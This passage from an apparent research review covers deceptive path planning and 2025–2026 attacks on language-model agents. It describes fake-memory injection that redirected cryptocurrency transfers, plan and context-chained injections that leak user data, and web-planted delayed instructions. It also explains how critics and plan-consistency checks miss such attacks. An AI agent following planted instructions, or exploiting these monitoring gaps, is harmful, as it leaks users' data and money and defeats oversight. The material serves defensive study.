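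The timing of the obstacle made a large difference. Suttle and colleagues identify a critical deception window, during which the observer's beliefs depend strongly on where the agent is and an obstacle can still lengthen its route a lot. The window ran from step 1 to step 5 on one grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. During the window, the new methods generally led to shorter routes than the older ones and did at least as well as the cautious planner, although the older ambiguity method overtook them after step 26 on the second grid. Results outside the window were mixed. The defender is therefore easiest to mislead when blocking the agent would do the most good. If the defender waits for better evidence, the obstacle may come too late to matter.

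### Several deceivers at once

*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) describes an agent that plans a few steps at a time instead of computing a complete route. The agent lists every short sequence of moves, typically three steps long, and gives each a cost based on its progress towards the true goal and the decoy. It picks a sequence at random with probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost), takes one or more steps, and plans again. It can therefore respond to a new obstacle or a moving decoy without recalculating everything. Its routes closely followed one computed by the method of Savas and colleagues when λ was 12, and varied more when λ was 4.

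Several agents can plan together by choosing a combination of sequences. In one simulation, two agents shared a budget of 1,500 steps and could use 450 of them for deception. When one agent's moves counted four times as much as the other's, the other agent made the larger detours. In a volleyball example, three attackers run towards the wrong side of the net while one keeps the real attack possible. The program doesn't fix which player takes which role, so an observer can't learn to watch only one of them.

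Joint planning needs much more computation as the team grows. With four possible moves and three steps of lookahead, one agent has 64 sequences to consider, two have 4,096 combinations and four have nearly 17 million, unless the program discards most of them early. Fang and colleagues' simulations show that a team can plan such routes as it moves. But they assume a passive observer and didn't test the routes on a recogniser or on people, so the results don't show how many observers the team would fool.

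### An observer who learns

The observers described so far do not learn from earlier encounters. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 consecutive encounters between an agent and a neural network that learns to recognise its goal. The grids measured 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares and had five possible goals. The network had already trained on non-deceptive routes. In each encounter, it saw the first 40% to 60% of the route and assigned a probability to each goal. It then received the whole route and the true goal, and updated itself.

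Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method deceived the network well at first, because the network had observed only honest routes. But the method produces much the same route each time, and the network learned to associate that route with the true goal. By the last encounter, the network identified the goal early in the route. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every encounter also became less deceptive, because each adjustment was based on a version of the network that had since changed.

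Cao and colleagues' own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a second kind of update. After each encounter, the agent changes its policy to lower the probability the network assigns to its true goal and to even out the probabilities of the other goals. After every two encounters, it also revises the policy these changes start from, so it can adapt faster to the network's next version. In 100 repetitions of the experiment, this agent kept the probability of its true goal lower than any other method did, but took slightly longer routes. In another test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the network rated most likely. They caught every agent more often as the network gained experience, but the Deceptive Meta Planning agent's capture rate stayed the lowest and rose the most slowly.

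An observer who learns can therefore recover most of what a fixed deception hides and some of what an adaptive one hides. It is less clear how much of this would carry over to a real defender, because the network is given the true goal after every encounter, whereas a defender may never find out what an undetected intruder wanted. Cao and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the true goal changes between encounters. If it doesn't, the network may partly be learning which goal the agent always has.

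The deceiver also has the unusual advantage of receiving the network's full probabilities after every encounter, and both kinds of update depend on this feedback. If a defender kept the recogniser's output secret, the agent would have to guess how well it had deceived the recogniser, though it could still learn something from whether anyone tried to stop it.

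## 2025–2026: attacks that change a language-model agent's plan

The route planners in the last section hide a goal they have from the start, whereas in the attacks of 2025 and 2026 an outsider deceives the agent.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, by Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, describes an early example, an attack on ElizaOS, which is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS saves all users' conversations in one shared database and reloads recent entries with every request. In March 2025 the researchers sent an ElizaOS agent a message on the chat platform Discord. The message contained an invented conversation in which the agent had already agreed to send every transfer to the attacker's account, and it ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When it later received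 a transfer request on X, it sent the currency to the attacker's account. The researchers used a test network, so nobody lost money.

They also compared false memories with prompt injection on a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model they tested but now an old one, resisted nearly all the prompt injections, but the false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The best of three detectors missed about half of the planted entries, which look like records of things the agent has already accepted. Further training worked much better, cutting the attack success rate against a small open model from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only on tasks that need a single action.

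### Writing into a stored plan

In June 2025 Patlan and some of the same co-authors turned to web-browsing agents in *Context manipulation attacks*. Patlan and colleagues write the agent's context as

C = (p, d, k, h)

where the letters stand for the prompt, external data, fixed knowledge and history. Given C, the language model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions, and the agent takes the most probable one. The result updates d and h, so a change to the context at one step can affect every later step.

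An attacker inserts some text δ, of limited size, into one part of the context. Writing ⊕ for insertion and P for a stored plan, the attacks are:

- Indirect prompt injection: (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)
- Memory injection: (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ)
- Plan injection: (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

Plan injection suits Agent-E, which starts each session with no history to falsify but has a written plan to which an attacker can add a step. Browser-use has no written plan, so the researchers altered its history instead.

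They tried three types of injection. An unrelated injection adds the attacker's step, such as sending the user's address to a website during a search for recipes. Agent-E usually rejects this because its planner compares the step with the request. A task-aligned injection fits the subject of the request, such as a recommendation for a particular grocery app. A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps that make the attacker's step seem necessary. The agent might look for restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and then send the address to the attacker's site. The false office rule about an outside reviewer works in the same way, by making the harmful step seem part of the user's task.

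The first test covered Agent-E, with GPT-4o as its planner. It had 15 tasks in each of four categories, and the researchers ran each task five times. Success depended heavily on the category:

- On factual questions, unrelated injections never changed the answer and task-aligned ones did so 18.7% of the time.
- On questions of opinion, the rates were 70.7% and 94.7%.
- Task-aligned injections got the agent to advertise a product 78.7% of the time.
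- For sending private data to an outsider, the rates were 0% for unrelated injections, 35.6% for task-aligned ones and 53.3% for context-chained ones.

The highest rate is the least alarming, because an agent that names the wrong product as the most influential in history has given a bad answer but may have taken the same steps as before. The attacks clearly add an unauthorised action to the plan only in the privacy tests.

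The second test compared the two agents on 45 web tasks in which the attacker tried to steal the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, prompt injection and plan injection both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added a warning to the agents' instructions and put markers around retrieved content to label it as data. Prompt injection became much less effective, but context-chained injections still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. Task-aligned injections succeeded 20.6% and 31% of the time, respectively.

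Agent-E's separate planner probably helped, but the comparison is imperfect because the attacker altered a plan in one agent and a history in the other. Unsurprisingly, the markers did little against plan injection, since they surround text from the web and the attacker's step was already inside the agent's own plan.

### How an attacker gets into memory

Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can't change the request, the web pages or the agent's code. But it can write to the stored plan, and because Agent-E's plan lasts for only one session, the attacker must change it while the agent is working. In the second test, a language model tailored each injection to what the agent had done so far, so the attacker must also read the session. A malicious browser extension might do both, but it could probably take the user's address directly. The success rates therefore apply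 only after a break-in, and the tests don't measure how often one occurs.

Evidence is mixed on whether outside text can reach an agent's memory without a break-in. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which keep instructions and preferences in ordinary text files. In early trials, the researchers found it difficult to get the agents to overwrite these files by showing them untrusted content. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user. Developers can also install an attacker's text themselves, since many copy instruction files that strangers have shared online.

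Gadgil and colleagues found that once the text was in the files, it often worked, even on models much newer than GPT-4o. They planted an instruction to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, then gave the agent a routine programming task that didn't mention the package. Claude Opus 4.7 ran the installation in nine of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in eight. Neither model ever followed a planted instruction to write code that prints the user's private key. The installation looks like an ordinary preparatory step in the plan.

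GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but it accepted the instruction as legitimate, moved it to a file that the agent loads in every session and told the user to run the installation. Opus 4.7 recognised a different planted instruction, to recommend a particular credit card, and refused to follow it. When the researchers repeated that attack over several sessions, the instruction was still in the file after nine out of ten sequences, because Opus usually asked the user whether to delete it. A weaker model that later opened the same files could still follow it.

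### Memories planted through web pages

Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, tested an attacker who can only write on public web pages. While shopping for the user, an agent views a product page that contains a hidden instruction and saves a record of everything it saw. The instruction applies only under certain conditions on a different website, so the agent completes the shopping task normally. When the user asks for something related days later, the agent retrieves the old record, and the instruction leads it to add a step to the new task, such as posting a favourable review.

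The delay makes the attack hard to trace. Chu points out that planting the text looks like an ordinary write to memory and using it looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both. The delay also lets the attack bypass a rule that limits the agent to the website needed for its current task, because the agent has permission to use the second site by the time the instruction takes effect.

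Zou and colleagues used about 280 pairs of tasks and three kinds of instruction. One was a plain command, one imitated an urgent system message, and one told the agent to act if it was having trouble with the website. They tested the third kind on normal websites and with artificial faults, which dropped 40% of clicks, reversed scrolling and scrambled typed text. The table gives the share of second tasks in which the agent took the attacker's action.

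| Model | Plain command | System message | "If in trouble", no faults | "If in trouble", with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that agents become much easier to manipulate when they struggle. At least part of the increase has a simpler explanation. The instruction applied only when the agent was having trouble, and the faults ensured that it was. Agents also had up to 37 steps with the faults and only 15 without them, which gave them more chances to act. The researchers could have separated these effects by testing the plain command with the same faults, but they didn't report such a test.

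The rates also cover only attacks that have already got through two stages, because the researchers put the hidden instruction into the saved record themselves and gave the agent that record instead of letting it search its memory. When agents browsed freely, they came across the poisoned page in 59% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and instruction. Under free browsing, the success rate of the plain command against GPT-OSS-120B fell from 19.5% to 13.5%. The agents were also not very capable. Even without an attack, GPT-5.2 completed only 17% of its tasks.

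*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent of these studies and has 288 cases. In one case, an imported note contains an instruction for the agent to name a different company as the recipient of travel refunds. The researchers delete the note and start a new session, in which the user asks for an ordinary expense summary. The agent writes a complete summary but names the wrong recipient for the refunds.

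Wang and colleagues ran the cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that had retained a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In 56% of them, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as loops or contradictions. Detectors that look for a steered plan in the trajectory would find little unusual behaviour in those sessions.

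These percentages leave out every case in which the agent didn't retain the rule. The first session also made retention more likely, because the task included an explicit request to adopt a working convention and the researchers allowed a second attempt if the first failed. A separate test on a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, included every run and allowed only one attempt. A picture on a product page contained an instruction to remember to rank a weak product first. In a later session, with the page gone, the agent ranked that product first 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% after an ordinary picture. The same instruction in text worked 42.5% of the time.

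### PlanFlip: four ways to mislead a planner

All the attacks above reach the planner through something the agent has stored. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) instead inserts a fake tool result or a fake retrieved document into the planner's input just before it writes the plan. Some defences would block this route by settling the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, but *SPA* (2026) notes that a malicious tool description can mislead a planner before any tool has returned a result.

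Wang's system adds a critic to the planner and the executor, which works with simulated tools. The critic compares the plan and its outputs with the goal, then labels the run aligned, drifted or unsafe. The same language model plays all three parts. There are four attacks:

- Goal substitution replaces the objective by misreporting what the user wants.
- Priority inversion invents a requirement that some other step must come first.
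- Context pollution supplies false facts for the planner to rely on.
- Role confusion gives the agent a false role with its own constraints.

Priority inversion is the closest to the false office rule, because both present the attacker's step as a condition for the user's task.

Wang argues that attacking a plan does more damage than attacking a tool call, because one injection can change every step at once. This depends on the agent, because if it replans after each result, a single false result can also change everything that follows. An attacker also doesn't need to change much of the plan, since adding one step is enough to make the office assistant leak the report.

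The study covered nine models and 3,479 runs on four tasks: a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan. Wang concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, because attacks succeeded most often against GPT-5, at a rate of 68%. Wang also concludes that a critic built on the same model as the planner can't detect the planner's errors, and that models trained to reason at length can resist the attacks, because the attacks never changed DeepSeek-R1's plans.

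All nine models are now old, and OpenAI has replaced even GPT-5, which had the highest rate. The results above for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 come from tests of memory, not of Wang's system. The way Wang measures success matters more than the age of the models.

### When a missed attack counts as a failure

*PlanFlip* counts an attack as successful if the critic labels the run drifted or unsafe. If the critic labels it aligned, the attack counts as a failure, even if the plan now does what the attacker wants. Wang also reports a "stealth" rate, the share of attacked runs that the critic labels aligned. The success and stealth rates always add up to 100%, so the stealth rate adds no information. Wang calls high success with high stealth the most dangerous result, but under these definitions the two rates can't both be high.

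The 68% for GPT-5 is therefore the rate at which its critic raised an alarm. It could be high because the planner is easy to mislead, because the critic is good at noticing, or because the critic raises alarms too readily. The appendix supports the last explanation for at least one task, travel planning, where GPT-5's critic flagged 52% of plans that nobody had attacked.

Wang has a second measure that doesn't depend on the critic. It compares an attacked plan with an unattacked one:

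plan change = edit distance / number of steps in the longer plan

The edit distance is the number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one plan into the other. A planner doesn't write the same plan every time, so the edit distance under attack means little unless it is compared with the distance between unattacked runs. The table averages the appendix results over the four tasks and, where they apply, the four attacks. These averages differ slightly from some of Wang's headline figures.

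| Model | Flagged by critic, no attack | Flagged by critic, attack | Plan change, no attack | Plan change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 69% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2% | 42% | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 | 7% | 41% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| o1 | 0% | 37% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 7% | 31% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
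| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The study's most solid result is that the attacks clearly changed the plans of eight models by more than their normal variation. This result doesn't support the claim about capability, because GPT-5's plans changed by 0.20 more under attack than without one, a smaller increase than for any model except o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The measure is crude, since one added step can do more harm than five reworded ones, but it gives no reason to consider GPT-5 the most vulnerable.

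Wang also argues that concrete tasks are safer because a bad step stands out, and cites Qwen-Plus's low rate on travel plans. But GPT-5's rates were highest on travel plans, from 90% to 100% depending on the attack.

In another experiment, Wang removed the critic and reports that every attack then succeeded on every model. Success is defined by the critic's verdict, so without a critic Wang counted every injected plan as accepted. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't measure how much protection the critic provides.

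Wang attributes DeepSeek-R1's zeros to the model's reasoning, which might filter out text that conflicts with the goal. But the figures also show no variation between unattacked runs, although Wang used a setting that normally produces some. The figures would look the same if the program had failed to read DeepSeek-R1's plans and recorded an empty list each time, so only examining the plans could settle which explanation is right.

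### Can a model check its own plan?

Wang bases the second conclusion on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose plans changed a great deal under attack but whose critics almost never objected. To find out whether the new plans were worse, Wang asked two other judges to rate 200 runs from 0 to 1 for how well the plan fitted the goal. Unattacked plans scored 1. Attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. So the critics had approved plans that fitted the goal less well, though on average the judges still rated those plans above the midpoint of the scale.

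One of the two judges, Llama-3.3-70B, rated its own plans in half of the comparison, although Wang describes the judges as independent of the models they rated. This weakens the evidence for Llama, but Llama's ratings are a bigger problem for Wang's explanation, which is that a critic sharing the planner's model misses problems because the injected text biases both. As a judge, Llama largely agreed with the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, and noticed the problems it had missed as a critic.

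Wang also asked models to criticise their own plans. According to the main text, this caught none of the attacks on GPT-4o or Llama, but according to the appendix, Llama caught between 30% and 100%, depending on the attack, and GPT-4o caught at most 10%. GPT-5, Qwen-Plus and several other models also flagged many attacks when they criticised their own plans. As Wang defines it, the critic receives the goal, the plan and the outputs but not the injected text, so it isn't clear how that text would bias it directly.

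The wording of the critic's instructions could explain Llama's results at least as well as the critic and planner sharing a model does. Wang would have to change the critic's model and nothing else to tell these explanations apart, but the study always used one model for all three roles. *PlanFlip* therefore doesn't show that the critic needs to be a different model, though using one may still be sensible.

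### Two checks and their false alarms

Wang proposes two checks on the finished plan. The first, GoalAnchorCheck, uses the planner's own model to score how well each step fits the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4. An average can easily hide one bad step. If four steps score 0.9 and a fifth, which sends the report to an outsider, scores 0.1, the average is 0.74 and the plan passes.

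The second check, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from another family write a reference plan from the goal alone. It flags the agent's plan if the plan change between the two plans is above 0.4. Wang tested nine models against four attacks and reports that, in 25 of the 36 combinations, 90% or more of the attacked runs were flagged by at least one check. Gong and Deng also use planning to check an agent's actions for consistency.

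We can't tell from these figures whether the checks work, because Wang reports no false-alarm rate for either one, and a check that flags every plan would score 100%. The second check may be doing this with DeepSeek-R1's plans. It flagged all the attacked ones even though the attacks hadn't changed them, so it would presumably have flagged the unattacked ones too. Wang counts these flags as detections.

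Other models would probably cause false alarms too. When o1 planned the financial report twice without an attack, its plans differed by 0.54 on average, which is already above the threshold. Plans by two different models are likely to differ even more, for example because one may split the work into smaller steps. Wang had unattacked runs for every model and could have measured the false alarms by running the checks on them.

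The office example shows the opposite error. Suppose the reference plan is `search`, `read_any`, `summarise`, `send_int`. The false reviewer rule adds `send_ext` before the last step, which is one insertion in a five-step plan, or a change of 0.2. The check lets it through. An honest assistant that uses `read_int` instead of `read_any` replaces one step out of four, a change of 0.25. The honest plan differs more from the reference than the plan that leaks the report does, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the honest plan.

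## What the older models say about these attacks

Most older work on deceptive planning involves two parties, an agent with a secret goal and an observer who tries to infer it. Plan manipulation involves at least three: a user, an agent trying to carry out the user's request, and an outsider who hides the purpose of some of the agent's steps. Few papers connect the two subjects, so most comparisons here, including all the calculations for the office assistant, are inferences from the older definitions rather than published results.

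### Who hides what

Cohen, Perrault and Allen introduced the term "keyhole recognition" in 1981 for cases where the observed agent acts without regard to the observer. Watching a manipulated agent is such a case, even though somebody else has shaped the agent's plan to mislead. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* similarly compares these attacks to social engineering, in which a con artist deceives an honest employee. It describes spotting the malicious input as the same problem as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

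An honest but deceived agent has no reason to hide its reasons for acting. If the company asked the office assistant why it was sending the report outside, the assistant would probably cite the false rule about an outside reviewer, and the company could check whether the rule exists. A route planner with a secret destination would give a false reason. But an agent's sincere statement that it is working for the user is no evidence that its plan is safe.

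Let g be the user's goal, h the attacker's goal, c the rest of what the planner reads and δ the attacker's change to it. The agent forms the plan

π = F(g, c ⊕ δ)

and the attacker chooses δ so that π achieves h. The agent must accept π as a way to achieve g, and the observer must not find π suspicious. The deceptive route planners only have to satisfy the observer, because the agent already wants to reach h.

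Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, come closer to a three-party model. Their agent wants to reveal its goal to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one. A truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible goals. The friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, and the hostile one can't. They score a plan by

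(goals the enemy still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) / (number of goals − 1)

If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows the goal while the enemy still has six candidates, and the score is a perfect 1. If it loads one package from each factory, the friend still has four candidates and the score is 0.4.

The same plan can therefore be clear to one observer and ambiguous to another, depending on what each can see. If the office log records "send" without the recipient, the attacker knows the report has arrived but the company doesn't. Kulkarni and colleagues' agent chooses what to reveal, however, while a manipulated agent doesn't know it is revealing anything to an enemy.

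### Steering an agent that suspects nothing

The older model closest to the attack was proposed as a defence. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief who wants to steal a diamond from a showroom with automatic doors. In each room, a hidden controller chooses which door opens and tries to lead the thief into a trap. The thief believes that one door in each room opens at random. Since each outcome is one the thief considers possible, the thief puts it down to chance.

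The controller knows what the thief wants and how the thief thinks the showroom works, but not which actions the thief will choose. It predicts them with

P(a | s) ∝ exp(κ × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the reward the thief can expect after taking action a in state s, and κ sets how reliably the thief picks the best action. The controller then solves a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Each state in it combines the thief's position, the action the thief has just chosen and the number of steps the controller has left. At each step the controller either leaves the outcome to chance or picks one of the outcomes the thief thinks possible. It loses whatever the thief gains. A trap ends the process at no further loss, but if the controller runs out of steps first, it also loses everything the thief could still gain. Because the thief doesn't know about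 the controller and so doesn't react to it, Cates and colleagues don't need game theory.

They tested the method on simulated tasks in which half of the agent's moves went astray, with traps in random places:

| Task | Agent's expected reward, no controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Grids, four sizes | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| Four rooms, 6 by 6 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Four rooms, 9 by 9 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
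| Collecting rocks, two smaller sizes | 735 and 869 | 0 |
| Avoiding puddles, four versions | 529 to 548 | 0 |

A zero means the controller could guarantee a trap. The program ran out of time on the two larger rock tasks. These conditions favour the controller, because an agent that expects half its moves to go wrong will accept almost any outcome. The rewards also come from the controller's own model of the agent, and nobody tested the method on people.

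The controller has a limited number of steps, K, because the agent may eventually become suspicious. Cates and colleagues assume that the agent compares its own model with an alternative in which every action is equally likely to lead to any state. K is the length of the shortest sequence of events that the alternative explains better than the agent's own model does.

This limit doesn't capture the suspicion they describe, which arises when the thief sees the same door open again and again. Suppose there are three doors and the thief's model has 12 states. A given door opens five times in a row with probability 1/243 under the thief's model and 1/248,832 under the alternative, so the thief becomes more confident in the wrong model. For the same reason, the calculation probably set no limit in the grid tests, and the program would have used its preset maximum of 15 steps. A thief does better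 by considering a more specific alternative, such as someone always opening that door. If the thief gives this a prior probability of one in a thousand, it becomes the likelier explanation after seven repetitions.

In plan manipulation, the outsider takes the controller's role and the language-model agent takes the thief's. A web page or an email can contain almost anything, so a planted statement rarely contradicts what the agent expects. Like the thief, the agent will find it suspicious only if it considers that somebody may have planted it. The controller can only select among real outcomes, but the outsider can plant false claims about how the world works. The outsider also often wants the agent to succeed at the user's task, because a trapped agent would attract attention.

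### Changing the world a planner or learner sees

Other researchers have studied how an attacker can make a chosen behaviour look best to an agent. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who alters an agent's rewards and the probabilities of what follows each action. The attacker wants the smallest change that makes a target policy better than every other policy by a margin ε:

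score(target policy) ≥ score(any other policy) + ε

With 10 states and four actions, there are more than a million other policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check the 30 that differ from the target in a single state. If the attacker changes only rewards, finding the smallest change is a convex problem, which standard methods can solve. Changing only what follows each action is harder, and *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, notes that it may be impossible.

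The attack also works on an agent that learns by trial and error. The attacker falsifies the feedback only when the agent departs from the target policy, so on average it falsifies less as the agent settles into that policy. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker alters the reports that reach the agent rather than the environment itself, which is closer to a false tool result. The attacker doesn't need to know how the agent learns.

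For the office assistant, a false reward and a false rule have the same effect. Under the false rule about a reviewer, the best remaining plan is the five-step one that leaks the report, and the next best takes six steps. The attacker could get the same plan by convincing the assistant that sending the report outside has a benefit worth more than one step.

*Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges* (Miller, Shafi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the traveller's start and destination fixed, just as plan manipulation leaves the request unchanged. The attacker tries to make a chosen route, perhaps one with a toll, the shortest by closing other roads with as little effort as possible. Every other route that is as short or shorter must be blocked, and closing a road blocks all the routes that use it. This is the set cover problem, and no fast algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the optimal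 solution unless P = NP. That difficulty gives little protection in practice. In *PATHATTACK* (2021), one version of the algorithm found the optimal attack in over 98% of more than 20,000 experiments.

A single false statement would have the same effect in the office. If the assistant believes that `read_int` is out of service, its only remaining four-step plan uses `read_any`. The plan still takes four steps and the manager still gets the report, but the assistant now has permission to send the report outside.

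Defenders can use a result from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), in which a designer changes an environment to prevent an agent from doing accidental damage. The agent's policy is guaranteed to stay the same if the designer changes only features that the policy doesn't depend on. The same is true of an attacker's changes, so text that a plan doesn't depend on can't alter the plan. This doesn't help with data-dependent tasks such as the to-do list.

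### The attacks in planning terms

Each attack from 2025 and 2026 changes some part of the planning task as the agent understands it. An observer who has the correct version of the task sees different signs depending on which part has changed:

| Attack | What the agent gets wrong | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | The goal | A sensible plan for another goal |
| False priority | An action's preconditions | An extra or misplaced step |
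| False fact | The current state, or what an action does | An odd route, or a plan that fails |
| False role | Which goals and limits apply | A plan that serves an additional goal |
| False report of completion | Which steps it has finished | A plan that stops early |
| Context-chained injection | Several preconditions in a row | A series of small detours |

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* describes the false report of completion, in which a planted signal makes the agent skip the remaining retrieval and checking steps. *PIPES* (2026) covers false facts, where an attacker uses control of one component of a tool's response to change the agent's view of its environment.

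Goal recognition is best suited to goal substitution, because the agent has switched goals, and least suited to pure reordering. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) includes changes to the dependencies between actions in its classification of prompt injections. Suppose the user wants the manager to see a report before a client outside the company receives it. An attacker who reverses the two sends adds no action and leaves the same facts true at the end. A STRIPS goal lists only those final facts, so both orders achieve it. To rule out the reversed order, the defender would have to add a fact such as "manager has approved" and make it a precondition of `send_ext`.

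A context-chained injection resembles a route with a late last deceptive point. In the recipe example from Patlan and colleagues, each step followed from the one before. Only the last step, sending the user's address to the attacker, was clearly wrong, and by then it was too late to prevent the harm. A monitor is more likely to miss this drift if it compares each step with the previous one than if it compares each step with the original request.

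Attacks that stay close to the user's task seem to work better. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with injections that kept most of a correct result but added an error or some harm. On every model, these succeeded more often than injections with a fixed, unrelated aim. One model trained specifically to resist prompt injection followed 3.2% of the unrelated instructions within three attempts, but 36.7% of those that sought a plausible error. Closeness may not fully explain the difference, because the program that wrote the plausible attacks had a correct answer to work from. *Hidden in Memory* also reports that agents acted on planted goals much more often when the goals were closely related to the user's task.

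The office assistant can hide an attack better than a vehicle can hide its destination. Masters and Sardina's recogniser compares how much closer the agent has come to each goal since the start. On a map, an agent that visits a decoy has to leave it again, which makes the decoy less probable. The assistant loses no progress towards its decoy, because a sent email stays sent. Suppose it sends the report to the manager and then to the outsider. After the first send, the user's goal is four steps closer than at the start and stays that way. The attacker's goal is four steps closer only after the last step. With equal priors, the attacker's goal therefore never looks more likely than the user's, and the last deceptive point is the end of the plan. The attacker needs only one extra step because the user wanted the decoy anyway.

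### From recognising a goal to checking a plan

The guards in the route-planning examples don't know where the convoy is going, but the defender of an office assistant has the advantage of knowing the user's stated goal. The defender can therefore check whether the agent's plan serves only that goal, rather than having to work out which goal the agent is pursuing.

In a classical planning task, the defender can do part of this check simply by removing one action at a time and testing whether the rest still achieves the user's goal. If the assistant plans to send the report to both the outsider and the manager, the plan still works without `send_ext`, so that step is unnecessary. The defender doesn't need a list of possible attacks, an estimate of how common they are or a value for β.

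Knowing the user's goal also makes it easier to intervene. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) describes police who want to stop a fugitive but don't know which station the fugitive will use. To be sure of stopping the fugitive, they must block a landmark that all the remaining goals share. In the office example, the shared landmarks are finding, reading and summarising the report, and blocking any of them would also stop the user's task. A defender who knows the user's goal needs to block only the permission to send outside.

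The removal test has to use the correct model of the actions. If the defender's model also includes the false rule about the reviewer, `send_ext` counts as necessary and passes. *The Task Shield* (2024) has the same weakness. It requires every instruction the agent follows to contribute to at least one of the user's instructions, and sending the report to the reviewer does contribute if the rule is real. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) generalises this argument. If an agent can't tell whether a claim is true, any fixed policy will sometimes allow an attack or block a legitimate action. Checking the claim against company records or asking the user can remove the uncertainty, and the paper's theorem doesn't prove that every agent will face such a case.

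#### Vague requests

A plan can be checked against a goal only if the goal is clear enough. If the user asks the assistant to send the report "to everyone who needs it", it is unclear whether the plan should include an outside reviewer. The assistant could ask, but Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, found that asking can also expose it to attack. They took tasks from an existing benchmark and removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent had to request it. The attacker's instruction arrived with the answer. Attacks on OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the request was complete and the instruction came from an ordinary tool.

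Sehwag and colleagues separated the effect of needing clarification from the effect of the channel that carries the answer. The channel consistently increased the attacks' success rate, whereas the effect of needing clarification varied between models, so the results don't show that vagueness alone makes agents easier to manipulate. A company could therefore safely let its agent ask the user for clarification if outsiders had no way to add text to the reply.

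#### Many valid plans

Most requests can be fulfilled in several ways, so a plan that differs from the expected one is weak evidence of manipulation. Gong and colleagues had this problem when they built their benchmark. A changed answer might be an error, a paraphrase or another valid answer, so they used both language models and people to check.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the check into two yes-or-no judgments, one on whether the trajectory so far serves the user's objective and one on whether the next action does. In one example, a cooking assistant has to find a recipe and order the ingredients. Checking the pantry is a reasonable part of the task, but buying a pan because the recipe recommends one goes beyond it. Siu and colleagues treat these judgments as oracles, ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, and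 consider how to approximate the first accurately an open problem.

#### Plans that serve both goals

Some plans pass both judgments and still give an outsider control. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, text on a recipe website tells the assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. The assistant needs to pay, so the trajectory and the action both serve the user. They nevertheless call this a violation, because only the user should choose the payment method. They add a condition on the source of each instruction, which makes their definition of a secure action, in simplified form:

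trajectory serves the user AND action serves the user AND (source is trusted OR action serves the user) AND data flow is permitted

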